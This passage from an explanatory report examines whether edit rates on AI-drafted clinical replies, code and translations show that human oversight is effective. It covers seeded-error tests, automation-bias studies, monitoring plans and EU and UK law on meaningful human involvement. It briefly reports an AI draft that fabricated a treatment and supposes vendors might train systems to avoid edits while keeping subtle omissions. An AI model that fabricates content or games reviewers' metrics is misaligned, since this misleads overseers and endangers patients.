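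Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested methods of this kind on inspections of software requirements documents with known numbers of defects. The methods come from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up again. Briand and colleagues grouped the inspectors' results to represent teams of two to six. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the recommended method, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates that were 27% too low.

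Having four clinicians review each reply would be expensive for a hospital. Two are still useful if the hospital treats the result as a rough minimum. An AI system could be a cheap extra reviewer, and Litvak found that different models caught only some of the same errors. But if the AI tends to miss the same omissions as the clinicians, adding it won't improve the estimate much.

If an organisation has only the number of errors that each reviewer found in each draft, and can't match them up, Gadrich and Katriel offer another method:

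errors per draft ≈ (first reviewer's average × second reviewer's average) ÷ covariance of their counts

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together from draft to draft. The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with ten defects per item and inspectors who caught 40% and 70%, estimates from 100 items had a standard deviation of about 2.5. The method also assumes that errors are scattered at random. If some drafts are much worse than others, the covariance increases and the estimate is again too low. Edit logs normally show where each change was made, so matching the errors is usually better.

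### How people perform on known errors

Song and colleagues studied what people did with errors that an AI system had made on its own. At a hospital in Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a simulated version of the record system. The researchers audited the drafts and found one fabricated passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

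All six physicians edited the same drafts, so comparing them shows that the amount of editing would have revealed little about their oversight. On a scale of word overlap where 1 means identical wording, one physician's final notes scored 0.54 against the drafts, while the other five averaged about 0.89. Yet at least four of those five light editors must have removed the fabricated passage.

Five out of six is a weak estimate of the catch rate because it is based on a single passage. One fabrication in 50 drafts is also compatible with a true fabrication rate as high as about one in ten.

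The audit also found six omissions. The researchers compared these with notes the physicians had written without AI help, not with the edited drafts, so they report no catch rate for omissions. The physicians had left out the same item in 21 of those 36 notes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety, but it could also mean that the physicians and the AI system missed the same important items.

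The 2023 mammography experiment had far more known errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly. The last column shows what their overall accuracy would be if only 2% of suggestions were wrong and they behaved the same way.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Overall, with 2% of suggestions wrong |
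|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 78.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 81.6% |

When suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In the last column, the two groups differ by only three percentage points. A hospital that measured overall accuracy with a good AI system would hardly notice which readers could catch the AI's mistakes, or that even the best readers missed more than half of them.

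There were only five very experienced readers, so their exact rates are uncertain, but the drop was large in every group.

Training does not remove the need for such tests. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received AI suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, but completing it did not guarantee that a physician could catch the errors.

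### Reading time, sources and tests

Records of what reviewers do before they accept a draft can help explain why they miss errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The researchers could link reduced attention to missed cancers only because they knew where the cancers were.

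Reading time is harder to interpret when the drafts contain no known errors. Reading times fell during Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists may have grown too trusting or become used to the software. In Seoul, the median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds without a draft to 32 seconds with one, and most physicians still removed the fabricated passage. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect took longer on average, but extra time did little for those who never tested the right case.

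Records of which sources a reviewer opened are more specific. If a draft gives a blood test result and the clinician neither opened the result nor knew it already, they can't have checked it. If they did open it, they could have checked the draft, but the record doesn't show that they did. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that looked up only one of the nine lines behind a brief caught about a third of the planted errors, though people may search differently. A hospital could similarly record whether clinicians opened the prescription before approving a dose.

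Edit records also need a sensible rule for which drafts count toward the edit rate. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the software in New York drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Counting all the unopened drafts as failures to review would make the clinicians look far more careless than they were.

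For code, the best addition is a saved copy of the tests that the reviewer ran. An organisation can later run them on a version with a known defect. If the tests still pass, they could not have revealed that defect.

### Comparing reviewers fairly

A clinician who gets complicated messages will probably see more faulty drafts than a colleague who handles appointments. Assigning drafts at random from a shared queue gives clinicians a similar mix over time. Where patients have their own doctor, the hospital can instead give every clinician the same set of test drafts, as Song and colleagues did.

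Randomly assigning drafts to reviewers makes their draft error rates comparable, but the share of drafts each reviewer edits still doesn't measure oversight, because some reviewers reword more than others. A fair comparison uses the share of seeded errors each one catches, and this takes a lot of errors. If one reviewer catches 28 of 40 and another catches 34, the 95% intervals are about 55% to 82% and 71% to 93%, so the second may not be better. A hospital would need about 120 seeded errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 70% and 85%. Most organisations would do better to test the team as a whole and use individual results only to decide who might need a closer look.

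### A monitoring plan

Suppose a clinic has 20 clinicians who review 2,000 AI-drafted replies a month. Its plan could have four parts:

1. Before relying on edit records, audit 300 random pairs of drafts and final versions to establish a baseline.
2. Every month, audit another 50 random pairs, whatever the edit rate is doing.
3. Track the team's edited share, counting rejected drafts as edited. If it falls by a quarter or more from the baseline, audit 300 pairs from that month.
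4. Twice a year, test the reviewers with 40 seeded errors in a separate copy of the system.

In the baseline audit, reviewers edited 48 of the 300 drafts, or 16%, so the clinic sets the alarm at 12%. With 2,000 drafts a month, chance alone would almost never push the team's edit rate that low. An individual clinician with 100 drafts would drop to 12% or lower by chance about one month in six, so 20 clinicians would trigger roughly three false alarms a month. The clinic therefore applies the alarm only to the team's overall rate.

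One month, the share of drafts that people edit falls to 10%. The alarm leads only to an audit, because the fall has several possible causes. The table shows what the auditor might find in 300 pairs.

| | Baseline | Better drafts | Weaker checking | Less rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 48 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Drafts with an error | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors repaired | 24 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
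| Errors escaped | 6 | 1 | 24 | 6 |

If the drafts have improved, the clinic can adopt the new edited share as its baseline. But five errors are too few to show whether reviewers are still careful, so it should run the next seeded test early. If checking has become weaker, the clinic should correct the 24 faulty replies and look for others sent that month, since there could be well over 100. It should then find out whether the clinicians had too little time, trusted the software too much or could no longer see the patient's record easily. If the clinicians have only stopped rewording good drafts, they are saving time without harming patients.

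The monthly audits are necessary because oversight can get worse without setting off the alarm. Suppose the draft error rate rises from 10% to 16% while the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. Reviewers still fix errors in 8% of drafts, so the share of drafts edited barely changes. But 8% of replies now contain an error that reviewers missed, up from 2%, so the auditor can expect to find about four such errors in that month's 50 pairs instead of one.

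## What happens when edit rates are used as targets or as proof?

The clinic's alarm depends on clinicians editing drafts only because the drafts need it. Once an organisation rewards or punishes people for their edit rate, they have another reason to make changes or to hold back, and no one can tell from the log which reason applied. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it.

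### Who wants more edits, and who wants fewer?

Vendors want few edits. GitHub and Red Hat, for example, both used acceptance rates to judge how useful their coding tools were.

Managers usually want few edits too, because editing takes staff time. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in real use. Five measured efficiency, but none compared AI-written notes with human-written ones in a structured way. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so other evaluations may be better.

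The pressure to save time can be severe. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), quote a senior manager at a multinational company who wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. They also report that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". If those reviewers stopped making corrections, that manager's figures would show the drop in edits as time saved.

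A compliance officer may want more edits. iCentric, a consultancy, calls an override rate of zero over many months a red flag.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives override frequency as an example of a performance indicator for oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention has design faults and shouldn't go into use until they are fixed. If the override rate rose from 5% to 15%, an official could cite the increase as evidence of attentive reviewers or as a reason to switch the system off, and both interpretations could be right.

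### Minimums and maximums

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error that matters, and a hospital requires clinicians to edit at least 15% of drafts. A careless reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 3% of drafts. That reviewer can meet the target by changing the greeting in another 12%, which takes a few seconds per draft, but 7% of drafts still go out with an error. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and rewords almost nothing else edits 9.9% of drafts and misses the target.

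A maximum edit rate can be more dangerous. If the hospital allows clinicians to edit only 5% of these drafts, at least 5% will go out with an error, however good the reviewers are. Without the limit, the careful reviewer would have let errors through in only 1% of drafts.

Some clinicians would get around the limit by discarding faulty drafts and writing their own replies, if the hospital didn't count those as edits. Patients would be safer, but the hospital would lose its record of the worst drafts.

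An edit-rate target could also lead vendors to train their systems to produce drafts that people don't edit. Such a system can learn from the errors clinicians noticed but not from the ones they missed, so obvious mistakes might become rarer while plausible omissions remained as common as before. This prediction is based on vendors' incentives, not a documented case, but it is a reason to be wary of contracts that reward low edit rates.

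### Paying translators by edit distance

Some translation agencies pay people according to how much they edit, which makes them a useful test case. *Rethinking payments*, from the American Translators Association, reports that when post-editing became common, some agencies paid for time and others treated machine translation like a partial match from a database of old translations. It describes edit distance as "probably the most transparent" alternative.

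*Wanted fair and simple compensation* (2011) describes a basic scheme for paying post-editors according to how much they change. They earn a very moderate rate for segments they approve unchanged, the full translation rate for complete rewrites, and an amount based on edit distance for everything in between. The software to do this has existed for years. *Solving the Post Edit puzzle* (2013) describes reports that give each segment's edit distance and a value for the work. The reports also show who made each change if the translator has turned on change tracking.

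Suppose the full rate is 10 cents a word and an unchanged sentence earns a tenth of that. If pay rises in a straight line with the share of words changed, then

pay = full rate × number of words × (0.1 + 0.9 × share of words changed)

The table shows what a translator would earn for a 20-word sentence under this scheme and at a flat post-editing rate of 5 cents a word.

| What the translator does | Words changed | Pay by edit distance | Flat rate |
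|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the sentence without reading the source | 0 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Checks it against the source and finds no error | 0 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Corrects one wrong word | 1 | $0.29 | $1.00 |
| Rewords half of a correct sentence | 10 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

The first scheme pays 9 cents for each changed word, whether or not the change was necessary. Under a flat rate, needless rewording and necessary corrections both take the translator time for no extra pay. Neither scheme pays extra for checking a correct sentence.

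People in the translation industry recognise these incentives. *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from GALA, an association of translation and localisation companies, warns that paying post-editors only by edit distance gives them a reason to make more edits, when the goal is to leave good text alone. *Edit distance and translation effort*, from the translation software company wxrks, says that some translators discard the machine's version while others approve most segments, and that the payment scheme can reward or penalise either habit. Elsewhere, wxrks reports the criticism that pay based on edit distance encourages unnecessary changes or rushed approvals.

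Translators have a simpler complaint, that they may earn less. Cinquemani, also writing for wxrks, says many fear losing the steady income they had when they were paid by the word or by the project. On a call GALA describes, 90% of the members present thought post-editors were usually negative about how agencies paid them. That figure reflects the members' impressions of other people's opinions and is not a survey of translators.

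The fear of losing income is reasonable, because edit distance can be a poor measure of how long the work takes. A translator who spends ten minutes checking a technical term and then leaves it unchanged earns almost nothing for that time. Even a conscientious translator might feel entitled to make up the loss with a few extra changes.

But none of these accounts measures how often translators add needless edits or withhold necessary ones. Finding many needless edits in an agency's files wouldn't show that edit-distance pay caused them, since Koponen and Salmi's students made many despite instructions to edit lightly. A good test would be to pay the same translators by edit distance for some jobs and by the word for others, using comparable drafts, then count the unnecessary edits and the remaining errors. For now, the case against edit-distance pay rests mainly on the incentives, which seem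 strong enough to make the resulting edit rates poor evidence of careful review.

### When people are afraid to make corrections

Polish job centres provide more direct evidence that people withhold corrections. GISWatch describes an automated system that the centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into categories and allocate different kinds of help. Staff could correct the system's result but rarely did.

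The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, attributes this to fear of punishment. It relies on Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser remembered a trainer warning staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves".

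This evidence comes partly from people's recollections and can't show how many corrections the warnings prevented. Staff may also have agreed with many of the results. Still, the job centres didn't need a formal limit to discourage corrections, because staff knew that someone might question each one.

The same imbalance can arise in any review process that requires a reason for changing a draft but none for accepting it. DLA Piper, a law firm, warns that reviewers may have to justify disagreement more fully than agreement, which can turn a tool for supporting decisions into one that makes them. An organisation could reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers for an equally short explanation of why they accepted each draft in a random sample.

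### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

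Article 14 sets no minimum override rate. It concerns what overseers can do, so a record of real corrections helps to show that they can intervene, though a lack of corrections doesn't show that they can't.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Many drafting tools are not high-risk, so Article 14 won't apply to them.

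Data protection law instead tests whether human involvement is meaningful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions made without such involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Dutch data protection authority quotes EU guidelines that require oversight to be more than "just a token gesture" and bar organisations from avoiding the rule by "fabricating human involvement".

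The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the new rules, Articles 22A to 22D, as more permissive and based on safeguards. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains what this means in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should

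- assess the decision before it takes effect;
- have the authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic and limitations;
- take the relevant data into account.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because occasional spot checks leave some decisions without any human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

Not every AI draft involves a decision of this kind. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives an AI meeting summary as an example that would usually fall outside the rules. A reply about appointment times probably would too. But if a council officer signs AI-drafted letters that refuse people housing support, it matters a great deal whether the officer really considered each case.

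### Do regulators treat rates as evidence?

Regulators recommend looking at how often people disagree with a system, but as one part of a larger investigation. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, written for the older UK law, calls analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject the output "a key part" of risk monitoring. Routine agreement alone isn't enough for the law to treat reviewers' decisions as solely automated, but it may do so if they also can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed the output.

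The Dutch draft similarly describes the number of rejected outcomes as a "starting point for further investigation". Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance, published that July, also lists override rates among the measures for ongoing monitoring. Neither the ICO's guidance, the Dutch draft nor the EDPS checklist sets a rate that counts as sufficient.

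These regulators also count something different from most edit logs. They count rejected outcomes, where a "yes" becomes a "no" or the reverse. If the council officer softens the opening of a refusal letter but still refuses, the edit log records a change even though the officer has accepted the system's recommendation. An organisation that offers edit rates as evidence of disagreement would need to separate changes to the decision from changes to the wording.

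Even a disagreement rate can hide a serious gap in oversight. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who used automated scores in recruitment. Most believed their hiring managers were making the decisions, but the ICO found evidence that managers often paid little attention to low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager reviews the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them.

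Suppose the system marks 200 candidates green and 800 red. The manager considers the green candidates carefully and rejects 60, then rejects all the red ones without reading their answers. The overall disagreement rate is 6%, which might look healthy, but the rate for red candidates is zero. An organisation could make the same mistake with drafts if it calculated a single edit rate across approvals and refusals, or across routine messages and medical advice.

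The other measures that regulators recommend provide much of the missing evidence. The Dutch authority suggests introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers detect them, and occasionally asking reviewers to decide a case without the system. The EDPS suggests planting anomalies, having more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, and auditing a fixed share of logs, such as 10%. It also recommends limiting workload.

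Regulators also look at working conditions. The Dutch authority cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Edit rates would not show that reviewers had received this training.

### The case for keeping the records anyway

An organisation still has good reasons to keep edit records in its oversight file. The software creates them as the work happens, so they are harder to invent afterwards than a general statement that staff review everything. They also show specific cases where someone used their authority to change a draft. If an auditor knows how often the drafts are wrong, a very low edit rate can prove that errors got through.

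The saved drafts are especially useful after an accident. Suppose a patient receives a reply with instructions to take methotrexate daily, when it should be weekly. Before the clinic can decide what to fix, it needs to know whether the clinician missed an error in the AI draft or introduced one while editing, and the final message alone doesn't show which happened.

An organisation's description of its records should show what it knows and how uncertain that knowledge is. For example, a clinic's oversight file could say: "Clinicians edited 320 of 2,000 drafts. An independent auditor checked 50 random pairs and found one escaped error. In the latest seeded test, clinicians repaired 28 of 40 errors." This is better than "Clinicians edited 16% of drafts, so oversight was effective", which infers effectiveness from the edit rate alone.

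An outsider may still fix on the 16% and treat a lower edit rate elsewhere as negligence. A clinic with better drafts, or with clinicians who don't bother to reword greetings, would then look worse. Clinics should therefore record changes to the software and the mix of messages alongside the rate, so that outsiders have a chance of recognising when a fall is innocent.

### Monitoring the people who review

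Edit logs are also records of employees' behaviour. The ICO's draft guidance notes that the legal definition of profiling includes automated analysis of someone's "performance at work". Using software to rank clinicians by their edit rates would probably count as profiling.

If the software then set their pay without meaningful human involvement, the employer could be making the kind of automated decision that data protection law restricts. The ICO gives the example of a factory worker whose pay for each shift depends on an algorithm's predictions of productivity. A fixed edit-distance formula for translators may be different, since the ICO doesn't count automatically applying a simple rule that a person set as a separate decision. The formula could still be unfair, and the logs would still contain personal data.

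More detailed monitoring can provide better evidence that people checked the drafts, but it is also more intrusive. GALA asks how closely an agency can track translators' time before the tracking becomes intrusive, and whether it should exclude pauses and research. Recording keystrokes or eye movements would intrude even more. Saved drafts can also contain private patient information, so a hospital has reason to restrict access to them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

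Monitoring can also damage the oversight it is supposed to measure. The Dutch authority warns of a "chilling effect" that makes reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that people may hesitate to override a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. The ICO says reviewers need to be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

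The Dutch authority says that an organisation should still be able to assess the quality of human intervention. A supervisor who sees an unusual edit rate can give the clinician a set of test drafts and discuss the results before concluding that the clinician was careless. This is slower than sending an automatic warning, but everyone else would learn from the warning to keep their edit rates normal.

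### Acceptable uses

Organisations can reasonably use team edit rates to decide when to order an extra audit and, if they also account for reading time, to estimate rewriting work. They can use individual drafts and corrections to investigate accidents or find recurring faults in the software. These records can support a claim that reviewers have changed decisions in practice, if someone has checked that the changes were more than rewording.

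Quotas, bonuses and disciplinary thresholds based on edit rates are much harder to defend. They give reviewers a reason to change the behaviour the organisation is trying to observe, and they penalise some careful reviewers from the start. An edit rate also shouldn't be the only proof of meaningful human involvement. A council officer who refuses housing support has to consider each person's case, even when the right response is to leave the draft unchanged.
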